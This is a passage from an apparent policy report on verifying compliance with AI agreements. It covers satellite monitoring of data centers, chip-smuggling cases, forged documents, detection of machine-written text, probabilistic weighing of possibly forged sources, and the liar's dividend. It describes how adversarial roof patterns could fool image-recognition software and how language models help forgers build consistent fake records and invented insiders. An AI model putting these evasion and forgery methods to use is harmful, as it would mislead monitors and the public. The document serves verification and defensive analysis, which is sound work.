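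Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences studies what such attacks could do to arms control. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (He, 2025) lists four threats to software that reads satellite images. An attacker could corrupt the program's training data, show the program something it misreads, work out what data it was trained on, or copy it by querying it repeatedly. The last two would mostly help the attacker prepare the first two. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), a survey published in May, covers the same field and cites several experiments with patterns in the physical world.

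In 2022, Du and colleagues put printed patterns on or near cars, and a program that looked for cars in overhead images then did significantly worse. APRICOT, a 2020 dataset, contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns in public places. Those patterns often failed when the distance, angle or light changed, though some worked even against programs that their designers hadn't used to make them. Software could also learn to spot the patterns. These experiments used cars and street scenes, so they don't show how well a pattern on a data center would work from orbit.

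A roof has plenty of room for a fine pattern. A building of 2,000 square meters fills about 22,000 pixels in an image at 30 centimeters per pixel, but only 20 in a free Sentinel-2 image, which is probably too few for the pattern to survive.

A roof pattern painted to fool image-recognition software wouldn't fool the Epoch AI analysts who study cooling equipment in satellite images, and it might make them curious. It would be much more useful against an automated search of a whole country, because nobody looks at the buildings the software rejects. Randomly checking those buildings would help very little. If one building in a million is a hidden data center, an analyst who checks 1,000 of the rejected buildings has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. Running a second program on radar or thermal images would work better, because a painted pattern would be unlikely to fool both.

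### What AI makes cheaper

AI reduces the work of planning a physical deception. India's team at Pokhran had to work out by hand when to move its machines and how to keep its cover stories consistent. A language model could help schedule deliveries around satellite passes and check that the number of parked cars matches the supposed number of staff.

AI also makes false tracks easier to produce, though forgers managed well without it. The fake sailboat races of 2019 and 2020 were already realistic enough to blend in with genuine traffic, and Bergman told Nautilus that software for faking positions was clearly spreading. AI would help most by supplying the kind of details the *Khat Shekan* lacked, such as a plausible owner and a record on every tracking site. But a forger can't add old voyages to archives that other companies have already saved, so a convincing ship would need a false history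 that began months or years earlier.

Searching for a pattern that misleads software is a computing task, so it gets easier as AI improves. The same progress helps monitors run more programs on more kinds of images.

AI does much less to reduce the cost of steel, power and cooling. The heated decoy would still need a building, a substation and $70 million of electricity a year, and the operator of a hidden site would still have to get rid of its heat.

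## Forged documents, leaks and online traces

Language models have made forged contracts almost free to write, and forging one takes no steel, power or cooling water. Analysts still need documents, because satellite images don't show who is paying for a data center or which chips the owner has ordered. They have to check both that a document is authentic, meaning it comes from the office or person it appears to come from, and that it is accurate, meaning its contents are true. An applicant can, for example, put a false number in a genuine permit application.

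### What the records can show

| Record | What it can show about an AI program | Who keeps the original | How false information gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement notice | Chips that a university, army unit or state company wants | Government tender website | The buyer hides its name or disguises the product |
| Permit or investment approval | Planned power, size and equipment | Local authority | The applicant exaggerates |
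| Company registration | Owners, directors and address | Government registry | The real owner uses a front |
| Customs record | Declared goods, value and destination | Customs service; data companies sell copies | The shipper declares something false |
| Job advertisement | Skills and locations | Employer or job site | Anyone can post one |
| Research paper or model release | Staff, methods, sometimes hardware | Publisher or hosting site | The developer leaves things out |
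| Insider's account | Plans and activity inside a building | Often nobody | The insider lies or doesn't exist |

An authentic, accurate paper can still mislead people. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips for about $5.6 million. DeepSeek stated in the paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated it as the cost of developing the model.

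Chinese state buyers publish a surprising amount about their purchases. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and found notices that named restricted Nvidia chips. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, often within large orders for many products. Epoch AI, however, estimates that smugglers moved about 280,000 chips into China in 2025. Procurement records therefore show that restricted chips are reaching Chinese buyers, but they are very weak evidence of how many.

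### The planned data centers in Xinjiang

In July 2025 Bloomberg News reported that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centers in the western deserts. Its journalists had pieced the plan together from investment approvals, tender documents and company filings (*China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips to fulfil its AI ambitions*, 2025). RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* lists 39 projects, which local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai approved in the last quarter of 2024. About 70 percent of the computing power was to go into one compound in Yiwu County.

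Other outlets repeated the story without adding evidence. Tom's Hardware reported about 80,500 chips in the Yiwu compound, but that figure is simply 70 percent of 115,000.

Bloomberg's reporters confirmed that construction was going on in Yiwu, but Bloomberg said it had found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so. The documents didn't explain how the firms would get hardware that nobody could legally sell them without an American license. The companies and officials declined to comment, and eight data center operators in Yiwu ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then canceled.

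The documents are probably authentic, because a forger would have had to plant matching records with several companies and two regional governments. Their accuracy is more doubtful. A firm that promises a bigger project may find it easier to get land and cheap power, and some officials may want Washington to think its export controls have failed.

Satellite images could test part of the plan. At the 1.45 kW per chip in the earlier example, 80,500 H100s would need about 117 MW of IT power, so the compound would need a large cooling plant. If none was built, the plan failed or shrank, but finding one wouldn't prove that the chips inside were H100s, because they could be Chinese.

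American officials gave Bloomberg another reason for doubt. They knew of no smuggling network that could obtain more than 100,000 chips and send them to one place. Prosecutors have since alleged a single scheme that Epoch AI estimates involved about 80,000 chips, which weakens that argument, though nothing public connects the scheme to Yiwu.

### Megaspeed and the missing chips

Investigators of chip smuggling often compare how many chips a company imported with how many are at its sites. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. These figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of about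 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves 50,000 missing.

The missing chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia's staff didn't visit. The published details also seem inconsistent. If more than half of the imports were Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to the summary, Megaspeed had imported at most 68,000 older chips. But Nvidia's staff reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwells, so about 80,000 of the chips they cataloged would have to be older. The two observations may come from different visits, or "more than half" may refer to the chips' value.

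Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes later shipments that Bloomberg found in customs records. Nvidia may still have stopped selling to Megaspeed, because most of Nvidia's data center chips reach users through other companies.

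New York Times reporters went beyond the records for *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, visiting sites in four countries and interviewing more than 30 people. They found that Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which isn't necessarily illegal.

The Commerce Department has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and inspected it in person in June 2025. On November 23, 2026, it put the company on a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department didn't say in the rule that any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The customs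 records justified an investigation, but two years later the public still doesn't know where the chips are.

Even inspectors on site can be deceived. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer, alleging that they had sent servers to China and left non-working replicas in a Southeast Asian warehouse for inspectors to find. In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers there, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Before a Commerce Department inspection in December, one of the three, the broker Willy Sun, allegedly worked with others to loosen serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and move them onto the replicas. Sun also allegedly answered questions while posing as a law firm's assistant. An inspector checking the serial numbers against a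 list would have found that they matched.

Fortune (2026) reports that the evidence includes surveillance footage of the sticker swap. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the company isn't a defendant.

Epoch AI's estimate of total chip smuggling depends heavily on the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and these two cases account for 252,000 of them, or 89 percent. To estimate undetected smuggling, Epoch's central guess was that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the total, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate estimate based on the number of chip dealers in China was somewhat higher, and combining the two gave 660,000, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6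 million. The agreement between the methods is encouraging, but both depend on press reports, and some of the same chips may be counted in both.

### The Niger and Iran papers

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments claimed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Documents that seemed to prove this reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002, but the International Atomic Energy Agency didn't get them until February 2003. VOA reported that the agency's staff compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. On March 7, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" (Warrick, 2003, *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*).

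The forger was careless. One letter, dated October 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, and another cited a constitution no longer in force. CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), written four days after ElBaradei reported the forgery, accepted his finding and noted that the United States had expressed doubts when it handed the papers over. American officials had held them for about four months without exposing them. The IAEA exposed them in a few weeks, but the invasion still began on March 20.

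The argument over Iran's papers lasted much longer. In 2004 the United States obtained files, reportedly from a laptop taken out of Iran, that described work on explosives, uranium and a missile warhead. Iran said the files were forgeries. The journalist Gareth Porter supported that view because the warhead drawings showed an old nose cone, although Iran flew a missile with a new one in August 2004. But the studies dated from 2002 and 2003, and the engineers who wrote them may not have known about the new design.

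The agency couldn't settle the matter by comparing documents, as it had with the Niger papers, because it had received much of the material only in electronic form and the governments that supplied it wouldn't let the agency give Iran copies. In 2011 it judged the information credible overall, mainly because material from more than ten countries agreed on technical details, names and dates. A leaked graph revived the dispute in 2012, when two physicists noticed a gross error in its numbers. The error didn't show whether the graph was forged, since a real engineer might also have made it.

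In January 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of about 55,000 pages and as many computer files from a Tehran warehouse. Iran called these fake too. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors took samples at three sites that Israeli information had helped to identify, and found particles of undeclared uranium. A forger without inside knowledge would have been very unlikely to pick the right sites, though the particles didn't authenticate every page. Inspectors couldn't confirm leaked papers about a secret AI training run by taking samples at a site.

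### What language models change

A language model would have caught the worst mistakes in the Niger papers. A forger can now ask a model who held an office on a given date, which law was in force and how a ministry laid out its letters. Analysts should therefore expect fewer factual errors, which were the easiest sign of a forgery to check.

Forgers can also produce sets of records that agree. To fake evidence of a secret data center, a forger could write a tender notice, the winning bid, a supplier's invoices, the profiles of a dozen engineers and a local news story about the road closures, all with the same dates and quantities. Investigators normally trust a claim more when several records support it, but the agreement between these records would not be evidence, because one person wrote them all.

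AI also makes invented insiders more convincing. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Newer models are considerably stronger. An analyst who has only exchanged messages with a supposed laboratory employee therefore has little evidence that the employee exists.

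Flooding analysts with forgeries can work even if nobody believes them, because checking them takes time. In 2024 the Finnish company CheckFirst described a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that sent fabricated stories to more than 800 organizations, mostly newsrooms and fact-checkers, and asked them to verify the stories. Checking a tip about a hidden data center might take two hours. At that rate, a thousand false tips would occupy one analyst for a year, and if one genuine tip were among them, the analyst would have about an 8 percent chance of reaching it in the first month.

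### Spotting machine-written text

Most people can't recognize machine-written text. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed 4,600 participants short self-descriptions from job seekers, rental hosts and people on dating sites, some of which a language model had written. Participants were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. They were more likely to think a person had written the text if it used the first person or mentioned family, which a model can easily do.

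People get much better at recognising AI-written text with practice. In a 2025 study, Jenna Russell and colleagues gave 300 articles to five people who often used language models for their own writing. The majority vote of the five misjudged only one. Newsrooms and monitoring groups could recruit such readers fairly cheaply.

Software for detecting AI-written text has a mixed record. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent as AI-written. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues found that rewriting machine-made text with a paraphrasing program cut one detector's catch rate from 70 percent to 5 percent. Commercial detectors have since improved, and in 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best one almost never flagged human writing.

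None of these researchers tested procurement notices or leaked memos. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not reveal whether a document was forged, because an honest official may use a language model to draft or translate a tender, and a forger can write a fake without one. It is more useful to check who issued the document.

### Imposters and trusted agencies

Chopra reported that during the Iran war, accounts on X posed as open-source investigators and spread false satellite images. Such accounts were already a problem in 2024, when Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, told AFP that people could generally assume any recent account with "OSINT" (open-source intelligence) in its name was run by a "poseur".

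Researchers usually expose such networks by how the accounts behave, not by the content of a single post. ISD, a group that studies online extremism and disinformation, identified two coordinated networks from account metadata, reposting patterns and similarities in their posts in *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026). Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) describes how Darren Linvill and his team found an earlier set of 37 accounts. The accounts posted at the same hours, used the same less common version of X and repeated identical strings of hashtags. All were created in 2023, and almost all posted nothing until January 2025.

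A language model can vary the wording and timing of posts, but it can't change the date on which X recorded a new account. An operator can still open accounts in advance and leave them idle, as this operator apparently did, or buy old ones.

According to Brookings, researchers documented open-source investigators using supposed AI detection to dismiss authentic images. A guilty government would benefit from such dismissals without forging anything, an effect known as the liar's dividend.

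Professional channels failed as well. During the war, *Der Spiegel* and other German outlets published pictures from SalamPix, an Iranian agency. SalamPix passed them to the French agency Abaca Press, which supplied the German picture databases of dpa, ddp and Imago. A forensics company judged that three of the five images it examined were probably AI-generated, according to The Decoder. *Der Spiegel* removed all of SalamPix's pictures, and the three German agencies blocked SalamPix.

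According to the photography site Kaptur, each company in the chain vouched for the one before it. An editor who found the same picture in three respected databases might have taken that as confirmation, though all three had it from one source. The Decoder reported that an Iranian photographer later admitted feeding images into the chain from a platform belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards without labeling them. The Dutch agency ANP had supplied some of the pictures to the broadcaster RTL and warned it that they were AI-generated. RTL removed them and published an explanation of which ones and why, DW reports.

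### Records that foreigners can no longer read

China has made some of its genuine records harder for outsiders to reach. In April 2023 CNKI, the country's main academic database, cut off many foreign universities from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Wind, a financial data company, and several services that sell company registration data also restricted foreign customers' access. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that one reason was a series of American think tank studies that used such records to examine China's military and technology.

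The closure is far from complete, since WireScreen and C4ADS still found thousands of useful documents. But buyers have become more careful about what they publish. The Wire China reports that official procurement data hides some purchasers' names, which generally indicates a sensitive state-controlled organization. Hidden names also make the records harder to count. If fewer notices name Nvidia chips next year, the army may be buying fewer of them or hiding its purchases better.

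Restricted access to company registries also helps forgers. A foreign analyst who receives a leaked Chinese company filing can no longer look it up, and the person who sent it can truthfully blame China's restrictions. Copies that researchers saved before 2023 are therefore valuable, because forgers can't alter them and they preserve the layouts and numbering that a fake would have to match.

### Checking a document

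The best check is to get the document again from whoever issued it. An analyst who receives a building permit should find the county office's telephone number independently and ask for the file, rather than click a link in the message. Where archives are open, this exposes nearly every forged permit, however convincing it looks. It helps much less when the office won't answer or the government itself forged the document.

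Some details are hard to fake because they depend on someone outside the forger's control. In the American smuggling cases, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor bought Nvidia chips despite never having completed a property deal, and that a Houston warehouse relabeled chips with a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. A search of company and property records could have raised suspicion about both. Visits help too. According to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), the Commerce Department approved chip sales to a Chinese firm, New Matrix, whose registered address *The New York Times* found empty.

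Analysts also need a chain of custody, a list of everyone who has held the file since its creation. The list should go back to the first holder. The German picture editors, for example, could name their supplier but not the photographer. If analysts save the original file and its digital fingerprint on the day it arrives, they can at least check that nobody has altered it since, because any edit would change the fingerprint.

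Checking a leaked document with the organization it came from can endanger the source. In 2017 *The Intercept* showed the US government a leaked intelligence report to check whether it was real. Creases in the copy suggested that somebody had printed it, and only six people had done so. One of them, Reality Winner, went to prison. An analyst with a genuine memo from an AI laboratory may therefore describe it without showing it to anyone, leaving outsiders unable to tell it from a forgery.

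## Combining sources that may be forged

An analyst who can't authenticate a leaked memo can still check whether other evidence supports its claims. Agreement between independent sources is the main defense against forgery, because a forger would have to fake all of them. The strength of this evidence depends on how often each source would support the claim if it were false, and on whether one mistake or one forger could account for several sources.

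### What agreement is worth

Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a secret data center on a particular industrial estate. They have a thermal image, some customs records and an employee's account. If the data center exists, each source has an 80 percent chance of pointing to it. If it doesn't, each has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. The likelihood ratio of each source is therefore 80 ÷ 10 = 8. If the sources are independent, their ratios multiply:

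odds afterward = odds beforehand × 8 × 8 × 8

The odds that a data center exists are 1 to 9 beforehand. If all three sources point to one, the odds rise to about 57 to 1, or a 98 percent chance.

If forgery raises the chance of a false alarm to 40 percent, while a real site is as easy to detect as before, each ratio falls to 80 ÷ 40 = 2. Three sources in agreement then raise the chance of a real site from 10 percent to only 47 percent, although the evidence looks the same to the analysts. They would need nine such sources to get back to 98 percent.

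*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) describes the same problem in science. It argues that the value of a convincing result depends almost entirely on how often an equally convincing one would appear if the claim were false, and that generative AI raises that rate. Sharper pictures and more fluent writing add no evidence. The paper cites an experiment in which reviewers took 32 percent of scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine. If somebody were certain to forge each of the analysts' sources, and the fakes passed that often, each source's false alarm rate would rise from 10 to 39 percent. The 40 percent in the example is therefore not absurd, but nobody has measured the rate for evidence about data centers. It could be lower because many potential forgers won't bother, or higher because those who do now have much better models.

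The starting estimate also matters, for example in a search of a whole country. If one building in 1,000 is a secret data center, a building flagged by all three sources has only a one in three chance of being one, even without forgery.

### When the sources find nothing

If none of the three original sources points to a data center, each has a likelihood ratio of 20 ÷ 90, or 0.22, and together they lower the chance that one exists from 10 percent to 0.12 percent. But if the rival hides well enough that each source would detect a real site only 30 percent of the time, the ratio is 70 ÷ 90, or 0.78. Three sources that find nothing then lower the chance only to 5 percent, and analysts would need ten such sources to get below 1 percent.

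Forgery does much less harm when sources find nothing. Three sources that each have a 40 percent false alarm rate and an 80 percent detection rate still lower the chance to 0.4 percent if none of them finds anything. Fabrication mainly weakens accusations, while concealment mainly makes it hard to clear anyone.

### Several reports from one origin

The three sources in the example could all trace back to one planted file. The employee might have read it, the customs analyst might have used it to decide which shipments to count, and it might have led the image analysts to mistake an ordinary factory's heat for a data center's. In that case, the three sources count as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 2, and the chance that the site exists rises from 10 to only 18 percent.

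A forger who controls several channels also limits how strong their combined evidence can be, however many channels there are. If there is a 1 percent chance that somebody has planted the whole set, the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 100, so the sources can't raise the probability of a claim from 10 percent to more than 92 percent.

Sources can share errors even when none of them is forged. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared programs that detect machine-written text. One program missed 36 percent of the AI texts that another from the same developer had missed, but only 4 percent of those the other had caught. The paper left the first program out of its estimate because including it would have counted the same evidence twice. Similarly, two analysts who both use Epoch AI's cooling model would share its mistakes.

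It can be hard to tell whether sources are independent, even when the evidence is genuine. In March 2026 people on X dismissed photographs of a bombed square in Tehran as AI-generated. Shirin anlen and Mahsa Alimardani (2026) point out in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* that a second photographer had captured the same scene seconds later from another position. The second photographer's pictures are good evidence that the first photographer didn't invent the scene. They are weaker evidence that the distributor didn't, because both men supplied the same service, Parspix/ABACA, and ABACA had also passed on the SalamPix pictures.

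Rereading the same evidence cannot replace a new source. Kamitani and Shirakawa use a result from information theory to show that processing a record after its capture cannot add information about the thing recorded. Ten experts can correct one another's misreadings of a satellite image, but if the image is forged, they are all relying on the same false evidence.

The Federation of American Scientists describes satellite imagery as independent information that can support data center listings, whose accuracy varies. Analysts can use imagery to check the sites on a list, because an error in the list doesn't change what is at the site. Imagery doesn't help with sites missing from the list if analysts use the list to decide where to look.

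Monitors could measure their false alarm rate by running their entire procedure on cases where the target is known to be absent, as Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend. A monitoring group could have its analysts assess ordinary warehouses after a colleague adds forged permits and images to some of the files. If the analysts reported data centers in a third of the warehouses, the group would know that agreement among its sources was weak evidence.

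### The price of a consistent lie

Each additional source a forger has to fake adds to the costs and lowers the chance that all the fakes survive scrutiny. If each fake independently has a 70 percent chance of surviving, three will all survive 34 percent of the time and six only 12 percent. Faking only some sources is also risky, because a forged contract for 100,000 chips is hard to believe if there is no sign of a cooling plant.

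| Evidence | What a convincing fake takes | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous tip or post | Minutes | Perhaps two hours, often without a firm answer |
| Satellite picture with no known source | Minutes | Hundreds to several thousand dollars for a new image |
| Leaked memo or contract | Hours, and some knowledge of the organization | A call to the issuer, which is little use if the issuer is the suspect |
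| Ship's reported position | Software | Often a free radar image |
| Set of matching official records | Front companies, real filings and months of waiting | Registry searches and site visits |
| Insider who meets investigators | A trained agent with a false past | Interviews, employment records, other witnesses |
| Image in a seller's archive | An insider, a break-in or government pressure | An image from a company in another country |
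| Empty shell with dummy equipment | About $120 million per 100 MW | Thermal images or electricity records |
| Working building with heaters | About $1.3 billion per 100 MW | Chip purchases, insiders or inspectors |

The ranking is rough because nobody has estimated the cost of most of these fakes. In the first three rows, a fake usually costs less to make than to check, so a forger can flood monitors with fakes. In the lower rows, a fake costs far more to make than to check, except possibly in the last row, where monitors may need access that the rival refuses. An accusation based only on evidence from the first three rows is therefore weak, however many items it contains.

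Many checks cost almost nothing where records are public. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists free satellite images and free sources on construction, electricity, hiring and water use, and proposes linking them to detect hidden construction or training. The sources on electricity, water and building permits are American.

Forged documents used to be harder to keep consistent as their number grew. Ten documents have 45 pairs that might contradict each other, and 50 have 1,225. A language model can check all of those pairs in minutes, and it can compare the whole set with public records before the forger releases anything. AI therefore helps forgers most when the evidence is new, digital and entirely under their control.

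AI helps a forger much less when somebody else holds part of the record. A forger can't match a utility's meter readings without seeing them, and can't change the copies of a company registry that researchers saved in 2022. Monitors can use the same AI models to search for contradictions, but they need some genuine records to compare with the fakes.

Genuine sources also disagree with each other. Epoch AI's six sources for the power of each building at Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 MW, so a set of leaked documents that agreed to the nearest megawatt would be suspicious. But a careful forger can ask an AI model to add plausible discrepancies.

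### More sensors or more forgeries

These trends may favor the monitor, because more satellites, thermal cameras and radar images give a cheater more channels to defeat. Suppose each channel independently has a 30 percent chance of detecting a well-hidden site and a 10 percent false alarm rate. If monitors make an accusation only when at least three channels agree, they will catch the site about 3 percent of the time with three channels and 62 percent of the time with ten. However, their chance of accusing an innocent party will also rise from 0.1 percent to 7 percent, so they would still need a way to check the accusation.

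The pessimistic reading is that easier forgery weakens every source, including the new ones. Weak sources can still add up. If ten sources are each twice as likely to point to a site when one exists, and eight of them do while two don't, the chance that the site exists rises from 10 to 76 percent. But this assumes the sources are independent, and a single forger can now write the posts, the memos and the supposed insider's messages. More digital sources may therefore add little, while a foreign company's radar satellite adds a lot. The optimistic reading is stronger for the size of a building, and the pessimistic one is stronger for what people inside it are doing.

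Allison and Herzog turned a similar contest, over secret nuclear weapons programs, into a formal model:

Relative Advantage Index = concealment capability − detection capability

They set concealment at 20 and detection at 50, so the index starts at −30, in the monitors' favor. Concealment then grows along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120, driven partly by AI:

concealment after *t* years = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

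Here *g* is the growth rate. Detection improves in jumps, by 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven, because governments have tended to upgrade it after crises. As concealment overtakes detection, the chance of catching a secret program falls quickly to a floor of 10 percent. In the model, states attempt such programs at a rate of 0.05 a year.

Each scenario pairs one of three growth rates with either ordinary upgrades or a detection "moonshot" that adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six. Allison and Herzog also ran versions in which states make attempts up to four times as often once concealment is far ahead. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

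| Scenario and doubling time of concealment | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI, 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI, 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI, 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Most of these results depend on when concealment overtakes detection. With ordinary upgrades, the formulas give 6.3 years in the slowest scenario, 4.4 in the middle one and 1.1 in the fastest. After that date, each year adds about 0.045 expected undetected attempts (0.05 attempts, each with a 90 percent chance of escaping detection). In the fastest scenario, the moonshot delays the date by only about four months, so it hardly changes the result. Allison and Herzog conclude that early upgrades are worth much more than late ones, and that if AI advances that fast, governments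 would do better to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting weapons.

Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic, and the percentages are not forecasts. They based the scores of 20 and 50 on a general view that detection is ahead, not on measurements. The growth rates come partly from the pace of progress in transistors and AI models, and their model assumes that the ability to hide a weapons program grows just as fast. But a better language model does not eliminate a uranium plant's heat or electricity use. Their model doesn't let detection grow steadily, even though monitors also use AI to analyze images. Allison and Herzog write that raising the 10 percent floor to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula implies a reduction of about 6 percent.

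The fastest scenario has one close parallel in AI. Training efficiency improves an estimated sixfold each year, which halves the number of chips needed for a given ability about every four and a half months.

### The liar's dividend

Forgery also makes it easier to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the *liar's dividend*. In the worked example, forgery cut the estimated chance that the site exists from 98 to 47 percent. If the site is real, its owner can now point out that the evidence is more likely wrong than right.

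*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as the probability that an unsigned recording is fake. Suppose there are 100 convincing unsigned recordings, and 10 are fake. Someone caught on a genuine one then has 10 percent deniability. If the makers of 80 genuine recordings add cryptographic signatures, nobody can plausibly deny those 80. But 10 of the 20 recordings still unsigned are fake, so deniability for the genuine ones among them rises to 50 percent.

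Any side can dismiss authentic evidence as fake. After a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how some opposition accounts called the photograph AI-generated and later checks showed that it was authentic. Accusers sometimes add false technical evidence. When *The New York Times* published a picture of a crowd in Tehran, an account calling itself a research institute claimed to have found signs of manipulation, in a thread that drew over 600,000 views. According to anlen and Alimardani, the account had analyzed a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original photograph.

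*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, argues that a commander's claim that a recording is fake can have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges. A government accused of hiding a data center could similarly keep demanding further authentication of the evidence while it moved the chips.

In the largest experiments on the liar's dividend, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024, *The Liar's Dividend*) showed 15,287 American adults real scandals involving politicians, followed by made-up responses from those politicians. In the two studies that tested both text and video, falsely calling the scandal misinformation raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations when people read about it. In one of those studies, the share who opposed the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent.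 The claim mostly failed when people saw video of the scandal, though one version worked in a 2022 study, when more people had heard of deepfakes. The claims did not reduce trust in the media, and their effect on belief in the scandal was mixed.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a large effect for video in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. They showed 182 people in Germany genuine clips of two American politicians slurring their words, followed by either an invented apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after the false claim and about 3.0 after the apology. But an apology admits the offense, so the gap partly reflects how much confessing hurts their ratings. Only about a sixth of the effect came through people believing that the video was fake.

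The false accusation can also come from someone else. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch people a genuine speech about climate policy and gave some of them a bogus fact-check. Those people found the speech less credible, and the effect lasted at least three days, but their support for the policy didn't change. Fact-checks that called the speech a deepfake were less believable than those that alleged errors, but both reduced the speech's credibility by similar amounts.

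People's prior loyalties also affect whether they believe authentic evidence. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. But falsely calling an authentic recording an AI fake can fail. When the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol did this in 2023, the public trusted his claim less than it trusted an actual deepfake, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026).

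None of these experiments tested a government dismissing satellite images, and the participants couldn't order a second picture, as a rival government with its own satellites can. The dividend is therefore probably small for a large cooling plant that many companies can photograph. It is larger for evidence that nobody can collect again, such as an employee's photograph of a server hall that the operator has since emptied.

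Signatures would widen that gap. If satellite companies signed their images, a government would find them harder to deny, but an employee who signs a leaked photograph in their own name reveals their identity. An unsigned leak would then look more suspicious than it does now. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as ProofMode, which let witnesses control the identifying data attached to a recording. Such an app may help a leaker record when and where a picture was taken without giving a name, although in a small server hall the time and place may be enough to identify them.

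## Using open sources to check compliance with an AI agreement

How strong evidence has to be depends on its use, and the parties to an AI agreement could use open sources in three ways. Monitors could use them to choose which sites to inspect. They could also use them to corroborate a declaration, for instance by checking whether a site that a government lists at 100 MW has about that much cooling. Or a government could use them to prove a violation in public, to people who don't trust it. A leaked photograph of a server hall, for example, may be a good reason to send an inspector even if it is too weak to prove that a government is cheating.

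Weak evidence is enough for choosing which sites to visit, because a bad lead only wastes a visit. Corroborating a declaration is also fairly easy, because analysts know from it where to look and what to expect. Public proof of a violation is much harder, because the accused government will dispute every item and the accuser may have to keep its best evidence secret.

### How nuclear inspectors use public evidence

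The best-known public tip to lead inspectors to a secret site concerned Natanz, in central Iran. On August 14, 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building a nuclear fuel plant there. The Institute for Science and International Security bought commercial satellite images and concluded in December that the plant was probably for enriching uranium. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in February 2003 and saw about 160 centrifuges.

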